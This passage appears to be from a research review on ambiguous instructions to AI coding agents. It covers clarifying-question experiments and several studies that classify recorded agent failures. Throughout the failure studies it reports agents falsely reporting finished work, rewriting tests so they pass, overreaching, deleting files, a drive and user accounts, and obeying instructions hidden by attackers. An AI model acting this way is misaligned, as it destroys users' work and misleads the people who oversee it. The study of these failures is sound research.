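Requirements engineers use classes of ambiguity partly as a checklist, so a list of classes might also help a model ask better questions. Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025), in *Clarifying Ambiguities*, tested this with search queries and the small model Llama-3-8B. They didn't use the linguistic classes, which they considered too numerous and too hard to separate. Their three types were based on what the model could do next:

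- Semantic, where the query has more than one interpretation, for example because a word has several meanings.
- Generalize, where the user may want something broader than the query.
- Specify, where the query is clear but covers too much.

For "mirror effect in small room", the model might make the query more specific by asking whether the user wants to know how mirrors affect brightness, or more general by asking about interior design for small rooms.

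Tang and colleagues compared four prompts. The first only asked for a clarifying question, the second added definitions of the three types, the third had the model reason freely first, and the fourth had it reason about which types applied. They scored the resulting questions by their similarity to questions that people had written.

| Prompt | Qulac (web searches) | ClariQ (web searches) | RaoCQ (technical questions) |
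|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 77.9 | 79.3 | 60.0 |
| Types listed | 77.0 | 78.8 | 59.9 |
| Free reasoning | 79.2 | 80.0 | 60.5 |
| Reasoning about types | 80.6 | 82.0 | 62.4 |

Listing the types slightly lowered the scores. Reasoning about them gave the best result on all three sets, with a clearer advantage for the most ambiguous queries in ClariQ, where it scored 82.4 against 78.0 for free reasoning.

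Similarity to human questions measures usefulness only indirectly, so the researchers also simulated users who answered the questions, then measured the search results. On one set of web queries, the quality score was 0.123 without clarification. After one question and answer, it rose to 0.232 with the plain request, 0.238 with free reasoning and 0.244 with reasoning about types. Almost all the improvement came from asking a question at all, and the difference between the two kinds of reasoning was not statistically significant.

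In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models 30 business scenarios and used a four-part classification of ambiguity to identify what was unclear. Human experts then clarified the managers' requests, which improved the models' advice at every level of management, especially in how well it respected the scenario's constraints. This result is harder to interpret because the experts also supplied information, which would probably have improved the advice without the classification.

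The case for including the handbook's classes in a prompt is therefore weak so far, but the classes might still help an agent choose what to ask about. The agent could ask "Which server do you mean?" when a reference is ambiguous, and ask for a cut-off date when a word such as "old" is vague. Nair and Anish's retrieval method generates questions about unclear terms, but they concentrate on a single class and don't compare it with others. A direct test would give agents the same instructions with and without the classes, and count both wrong actions and questions.

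### The cost of needless questions

Asking about everything would prevent many mistakes, but few people would use an agent that did so. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the agent's preferred reading is wrong, L is the cost of acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of the question. The rule assumes that the user's answer would settle the matter.

Suppose a question takes a minute of the user's time. If there is a 20% chance that the user wants a different layout, and changing it back takes two minutes, the expected time lost by not asking is 0.4 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. If there is only a 1% chance of deleting the wrong backups, but replacing them would take ten hours, the expected time lost is six minutes, so the agent should ask. A question can cause a much longer delay if the user has left the agent running overnight, because the work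 may stop until morning. Even then, the agent can often do the safe parts first.

False alarms add up quickly when most instructions are clear. For example, we can apply the error rates that Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured to a hypothetical set of 100 instructions, 20 of which lack an essential detail.

| Model and prompt | Underspecified instructions it asks about, out of 20 | Clear instructions it asks about, out of 80 |
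|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, strong | 18 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 16 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 19 | 74 |

Llama detects slightly more of the underspecified instructions than Claude Sonnet 4, but it interrupts its user 72 more times over clear ones. People who keep getting pointless questions may start answering without reading them, and then even the useful questions won't protect them.

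Some questions burden the user even when an instruction lacks necessary information. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V2 often asked the simulated user about technical details that an ordinary user wouldn't know. More rounds of questions can also make results worse. On the web queries, the score for Tang and colleagues' best prompt fell from 0.244 after one answer to 0.233 after two and 0.213 after three.

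Trinh and colleagues built the cost of needless questions into their main measure, Ask-F1. It combines precision P, the share of questions that concern a real obstacle, with recall R, the share of obstacles that the questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four of five obstacles by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the database tasks, at 57.5%, although nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software tasks. This suggests that training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask, even if changing the prompt has unpredictable effects.

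If a mistake would be easy to undo, an agent can act on the likelier reading without stopping to ask, then tell the user what it assumed. Claude Code could have finished the second gravitational-wave run without pausing and added a line saying that it had raised the minimum SNR from 7 to 8. If that was wrong, Inguglia could have repeated the run, which took less than four minutes.

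## Sorting recorded agent failures by ambiguity class

Experiments with planted ambiguities show how an agent handles them, but not how often ambiguities cause trouble in ordinary work. Finding that out requires tracing recorded failures back to the instructions. Four studies from 2026 do part of this. They sort failures by what the agent did or why it did it, but none uses lexical, syntactic or referential ambiguity as a category.

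### A collection of 20,574 coding sessions

The largest of the four, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Developers saved 14,789 of them with SpecStory, a tool that exports coding-agent chats as text files, and put the files in public repositories. The rest came from developers who opted in to public logging between January and April 2026.

The researchers looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown between a developer and an agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. GPT-5.4 did most of the work, in three stages:

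1. It read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every breakdown, with quotations. It needed the whole session because a complaint in the eighth message may only make sense next to an instruction in the third.
2. It checked whether the quotations in each record supported the claim that something had gone wrong.
3. It labelled the remaining records by form, cause, damage and resolution, using categories that two researchers had developed from samples of the data.

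The second stage cut the records from 29,896 to 16,118. In 42% of the rejected records, GPT-5.4 had applied its own standard for how an agent should behave, for example by flagging an unrequested change that the developer hadn't objected to. The other 58% depended on things the logs didn't show, such as file edits made outside the chat. Two experts examined 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% genuine.

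So something probably did go wrong in most of the 16,118 episodes, but the method can't find failures that no developer mentioned. If an agent removes both copies of every duplicate order and the user never notices, the log contains no complaint. The method also misses small mistakes that developers fix themselves without telling the agent.

### What went wrong, and why

The table shows the percentage of episodes with each form of failure. The last two columns separate sessions in a code editor from sessions on the command line. An episode could have more than one form, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

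| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
| Overreached | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |

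According to the researchers, agents that misread the developer's intent had typically filled a gap in the request with something plausible, such as infinite scroll for "pagination", rather than misunderstood it completely. In some of the constraint violations, agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. In others, they marked tasks as done without the developer's required approval.

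GPT-5.4 also gave each episode one cause, or occasionally two.

| Cause | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.49 | 29.96 | 48.50 |
| Cannot determine | 26.85 | 28.97 | 22.94 |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36 | 17.65 | 11.15 |
| Acting before gathering enough information | 11.11 | 11.94 | 9.58 |
| Going beyond the request | 9.47 | 10.65 | 7.29 |
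| Losing earlier context | 4.30 | 4.37 | 4.18 |
| Default habits overriding a stated preference | 2.44 | 2.63 | 2.10 |

"Underspecified instruction" is the only cause in this scheme that covers ambiguity. It also covers missing information, as well as contradictory instructions, which were so rare that the researchers stopped counting them separately. If the labels are right, ambiguity in the strict sense is therefore a known cause of at most 15.36% of all episodes.

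The true figure is uncertain because some episodes have no determined cause. If underspecified instructions had caused all of them, the share would rise to 42%. This is very unlikely, because these episodes are concentrated among cases of faulty code and false reports of success, where the explanation usually lies in parts of the project that the log doesn't show. Underspecified instructions account for 21% of the episodes with a determined cause.

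Even when an agent misread what the developer wanted, GPT-5.4 identified an underspecified instruction as the cause in only 44.10% of cases. It attributed 73.68% of the constraint violations to a failure to follow a clear instruction.

These cause labels are fairly unreliable. Two researchers labelled 100 records themselves and settled their differences. GPT-5.4 matched their labels for the cause of the failure 72% of the time, compared with 84% for its form. The researchers had initially agreed on only 65% of the causes. The labels also depend on how the question is worded. In a test on 500 episodes, a prompt that asked only about the cause gave the same answer as the original prompt 61% of the time. The percentages in the table are less precise than they look, but random errors alone probably didn't produce a gap as wide as the one between 36% and 15%.

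Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of misalignment fell by about 0.8 episodes per 100 user messages each month. Constraint violations and false reports grew as a share of episodes, while misdiagnoses, overreach and faulty code shrank. These five trends, which do not include misread intent, had the same direction in editors and on the command line.

The total was falling, so a growing share doesn't mean that agents broke more rules per message. The researchers suggest that model developers may reward correct code, which they can test automatically, more effectively than adherence to a user's particular rules. They also warn that the models and the tools people used changed over the same period, so they can't attribute the trends to any single cause.

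### Public reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues started from complaints instead of complete sessions. Their 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them are GitHub issues. They analysed 100 by hand to define a set of causes, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. The others demonstrate an attack or describe a weakness that could lead to harm.

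The model's behaviour contributed to 168 of the reports, in the following ways. A report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| What the model did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Pursued the wrong goal | 76 |
| Expanded the task ("wrong scope") | 50 |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 27 |
| Ignored an instruction | 38 |
| Lost an instruction | 28 |
| Followed an attacker's instruction | 21 |

A misread instruction would most likely appear as a wrong goal or wrong scope. Zhong and colleagues put 130 reports in the top three rows together, so between 103 and 126 involve a wrong goal, a wrong scope or both. If all of these began with a misreading, misreadings would account for at most 43% of the collection.

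The actual figure is probably much lower, judging by the examples. The wrong-goal reports include the requests to archive or rename files that ended in deletion, and neither "archive" nor "rename" has a sense that would explain deleting them. In other reports, agents changed a program's tests so that they would pass, instead of repairing the program. The published descriptions don't quote what the users wrote. If a user wrote "make the tests pass", altering the tests would satisfy the literal wording, but few programmers would understand the request that way.

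Lost instructions are a different problem. A long session can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so the agent's software compacts it, and an instruction may disappear. Suppose a user asks an agent to sort their email and check with them before deleting anything. If the compacted session keeps the request to sort but drops the condition, the agent may delete messages without asking. The user's wording was clear, but the model no longer has the condition. When a model ignores an instruction, by contrast, it still has the text and may even have acknowledged it.

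Serious damage is much more common in Zhong and colleagues' reports than in the coding sessions. Among the reports where the outcome is known, 40% of losses were permanent. In the coding sessions, the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.50% of episodes, and 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. This difference isn't surprising, because people mostly write public reports about serious losses. In most of those 11 episodes, an agent went beyond what the developer had explicitly authorised, for example by finalizing a software release without confirmation.

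### Drifting agents and unread files

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how often the company's own coding agent went wrong. They studied hundreds of sessions that engineers had marked with a "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for the same problems in nearly 43,000 sessions from five weeks of normal use. The agent did not follow instructions in 15.95% of sessions and made unrequested changes in 6.62%. When repetitive loops and failed tool calls are also counted, 29.2% of sessions had at least one problem.

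These are shares of all sessions, so they can't be compared directly with shares of failed episodes. The category for not following instructions also mixes disobedience with misreading, because it includes agents that ignored a constraint, left out a detail or did something only loosely related to the request.

A second part of the project gives a hint about which was more common. Nanda and colleagues had another model monitor sessions in progress and send the agent a correction when it drifted. In one case, an engineer had asked for a particular review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent began collecting the changes and reading the code by hand. It ran the tool after the monitoring model corrected it. The agent recovered in 88% of sessions with a single correction for drift.

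The watching model worked from the same conversation as the agent, so if it could tell what the engineer had asked for, the wording was probably clear enough in most of those sessions. However, another model judged the recoveries and counted a session as recovered if the agent stopped drifting and made progress. If the watching and judging models had misread the engineer in the same way, neither the correction nor the judgement would have exposed the mistake.

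The rate of failure to follow instructions was 18.69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, but the rate of failed tool calls stayed at about 11%. The comparison is rough because engineers may have given the two models different work.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents read the files they need before acting. The benchmark gives agents tasks such as completing a function, moving it to another file, and running it. Most of the instructions identify the function or file by name and location, and reviewers checked that different phrasings of a task meant the same thing. Few of the failures should therefore be due to wording.

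The table shows how often an agent failed to read the right files. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among nine other agent-model pairings, all using models from 2025.

| Task | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Nine other pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 23.0% | 21.7–33.3% |
| Adding, moving or deleting files | 18.5% | 39.0–67.5% |
| Running or testing code | 73.5% | 51.0–98.5% |

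The measure counts agents that read too many files as well as those that read too few, so it overstates how often agents acted without looking. But Do and colleagues found by manual inspection that agents tended to act before they understood the project. For one task, they moved a file from an unrelated project into a folder and told the agent to remove the file that didn't belong. Some agents deleted the wrong file because they hadn't checked which files depended on each other. The folder's contents were enough to identify the intended file, so this was a grounding error.

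The researchers also tried adding written rules to the prompt, such as a rule to inspect relevant files and the surrounding code. With the open-source agent smolagents, reading failures fell from 52% to 39%, but the agent failed to complete its task more often, and its average rate of misbehaviour barely changed. With OpenHands, another open-source agent, the average rate fell from 18.2% to 17.0%. Misbehaviour fell much further when another language model selected rules for each task along with specialized tools that made certain mistakes harder, such as a tool that can only edit a single function. This combination cut the average rate from 18.2% to 12.3% for OpenHands and from 12.8% to 6.1% for smolagents.

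### Matching the categories to classes of ambiguity

The next table is an inference from the definitions and examples in the four studies, none of which makes this comparison. The middle column lists the kinds of ambiguity that a category could contain, whether or not anyone has found them there.

| Recorded failure or cause | Ambiguity it could contain | More likely or equally likely explanation |
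|---|---|---|
| Misread intent, wrong goal | Any class | Generality, missing information, or an agent taking a shortcut |
| Underspecified instruction | Any class | Generality, vagueness or missing information |
| Constraint violation, ignored instruction | Scope ambiguity with "all" and "not", unclear "only" | Disregard of a clear limit, or vagueness |
| Overreach, wrong scope, unrequested changes | Pragmatic ambiguity, as when a question might be a request | Expansion of a task whose limits were clear |
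| Acting too early, misdiagnosis, unread files | Referential ambiguity that the files would resolve | Grounding error or ignorance of the project |
| Lost context or instruction | Referential ambiguity, if a pronoun's antecedent disappears | Loss of a clear instruction |
| Malformed command, incorrect tool use | None | Grounding error or faulty syntax |
| Faulty code, false report, repetitive loop | None | Mistakes made after reading the instruction |
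| Following an attacker's instruction | None | Obedience to the wrong person |

Some failures in the table's first four rows could come from misread sentences, though their categories don't show it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, some developers had told the agent to write minimal code. One agent added checks for unusual cases to a script. Because "minimal" is vague, one developer could reasonably see this as a violation, while another might consider the checks part of any working script. Another agent turned a small change to one database column into a whole migration procedure, which is clearly not minimal.

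The overreach category also overlaps with misreading. GPT-5.4 recorded that the agent had misread the developer's intent in 39.29% of overreach episodes. An agent that answers a question by editing files may have mistaken the question for a request, or may have understood it and edited the files anyway, and the log often looks the same in both cases.

Many recorded failures fit none of the ambiguity classes, and false reports are the largest group of these. In one case, a developer asked an agent to check every item of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. When the developer tried to use it, it failed with an error because the database lacked a column that the program needed. Although "complete" can be a loose word, the developer had asked whether the feature worked, so the agent's reply was a claim that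 it did.

Errors in running commands have even less to do with wording. One agent joined two commands with "&&", which the developer's version of PowerShell didn't accept. A coding session was about four times as likely to contain an error of this kind if the repository's previous session with misalignment had also contained one. A persistent mismatch between the agent and the computer would explain this better than repeated ambiguous requests.

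An attacker can hide a clearly worded instruction in a web page or project file, and the agent obeys it as though the user had written it. Requirements engineering has no ambiguity class for this failure, since a programmer normally knows who wrote the specification.

### Ambiguities that a labeller would miss

Unconscious disambiguation affects people and models that analyse failures as well as those that cause them. GPT-5.4 was told to use the category "failure to follow a clear instruction" only when nothing more specific, such as ambiguity or lost context, explained the failure. If it overlooked an ambiguity, it could therefore have put the failure in this category by default.

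Suppose a developer writes "Don't delete all the logs", meaning that the agent should delete none, and the agent deletes 39 of 40. A labeller who reads the sentence as the developer did will think the agent broke a rule, although its action was consistent with the other reading, that it should not delete every log.

The order of the three stages makes such mistakes more likely. In the first stage, GPT-5.4 read the developer's complaint and summarised what the developer had wanted. It later labelled each episode from a record that included this summary, so it saw the instruction with an interpretation already attached, whereas each of Davis's ten readers would see only the instruction. The researchers who checked 100 labels worked from the same kind of record, so they and GPT-5.4 could both have missed a second reading even where they agreed.

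Hindsight can also cause the opposite mistake, because once a developer has explained what they wanted, almost any short request seems to have left something out. Under the labelling guide, an instruction counts as underspecified if it left "meaningful room for interpretation", but the guide gives no way to measure that room. Nobody has shown which of the two mistakes is more common in the data, so the true share of ambiguity isn't necessarily higher than the recorded share.

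The version of Davis's test proposed for pragmatic ambiguity would avoid both errors, because its readers never see the agent's action or the complaint. If they disagreed about what to do, a linguistically trained reader could identify the word or structure responsible. Full quotations from the coding-session study are available for projects whose licences allow it, so other researchers could begin with those, but the quotations alone may not be enough to reconstruct the files.

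### Deciding whether the wording was to blame

De Bruijn and Dekkers blamed ambiguity for a rejected piece of software only when four conditions held. For an AI agent, the conditions could be:

1. On at least one reasonable reading, the instruction called for what the agent did.
2. The user meant something else that the same words also allow.
3. The user is not merely objecting to a choice that they had left to the agent.
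4. Clearer wording would have led the agent to act differently.

The third condition is harder to judge for agents than for contractors, because developers often change their minds when they see what an agent has produced, and may have had no preference until they saw a result they disliked. The fourth condition is easier to test, at least in principle, because a researcher can rerun the agent with clarified wording, which would be too expensive with a contractor.

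Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that set out to clear a project's cache and wiped a whole drive, which they blame on malformed quotation marks. No reasonable reading of "clear the cache" includes everything else on the drive, so the case fails the first condition. It also fails the fourth, because the agent might still have put the quotation marks in the wrong place if the user had named the exact cache folder.

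The instruction may have been ambiguous about which cache the user meant, since a project can have several, but that would not by itself make the ambiguity a cause of the loss. If the agent had cleared the wrong cache, the first two conditions would probably hold.

**The professor's notes.** In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described asking Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes while he went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. ITHome's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记* dates his post to 6 November and reports that, when someone asked what the instruction had been, he said it was just to update the page numbers in old class notes. According to Prothom Alo, a Bengali-language newspaper, he also said he had not asked Claude to tidy or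 rearrange any files.

The request seems to have been ambiguous. "Page numbers" in lecture notes could mean the numbers printed on the notes' own pages or references to pages in a textbook. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, suggests the former. But NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes a message from Baude's screenshot in which Claude said that a page check had found one wrong citation, to page 485 instead of 484, and that it had not yet edited the notes. Claude had apparently been checking references.

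Neither reading calls for deleting a syllabus, so the first condition fails. Claude called the deletion an accident, and Baude recovered everything from Dropbox. Nobody has established the cause, and Tom's Hardware could not tell which model he had used. A warning such as "don't delete anything" might have helped if Claude had chosen to remove the files as part of a larger plan, but not if a faulty command had removed them. In either case, explaining what "page numbers" meant would almost certainly not have saved the syllabus.

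**The lost user accounts.** *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* describes another, less clear-cut episode. A developer wanted to let people log in to a service without passwords. The agent changed the settings of the service's user pool, which stores its accounts, in a way that made the infrastructure tool Terraform replace the pool. The developer said this destroyed existing users' data. After the developer complained, the agent prepared another change that would have deleted the pool again.

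GPT-5.4 labelled the episode a constraint violation caused by a failure to follow a clear instruction. Under the labelling guide, "constraint violation" applies only to instructions that the developer stated literally. The quoted messages include no advance instruction to preserve the pool, and according to GPT-5.4's own summary, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. On the published evidence, that label therefore looks wrong for the first loss.

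A new user pool might have provided login without passwords, so that loss arguably meets the first condition. It doesn't meet the second, because "without deleting the existing users" isn't an alternative meaning of the request. The developer took it for granted, just as Searle's customer takes it for granted that a hamburger won't come encased in solid plastic. A line about preserving accounts might have prevented the loss, but by supplying missing information rather than choosing between two readings.

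The second attempt is different because the developer had just complained about the destroyed data. It's hard to see what clearer wording would have added. If each episode is counted as one failure, the count can't show how many began with an unstated expectation and continued after the user had stated it.

The pagination episode comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Infinite scroll is a reasonable response to the request if "pagination" has the broad sense that server programmers give it, but the developer may have meant numbered pages. A request for "numbered pages with a next button" would almost certainly have produced a different design.

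Even so, the developer replied by asking how to reach the next page, and the agent answered that scrolling already did this. The developer may not have realised that the feature was there, like the testers in de Bruijn and Dekkers' study who overlooked the keyboard controls, or may have tried it and found that it didn't work properly. The published exchange ends before the developer says which.
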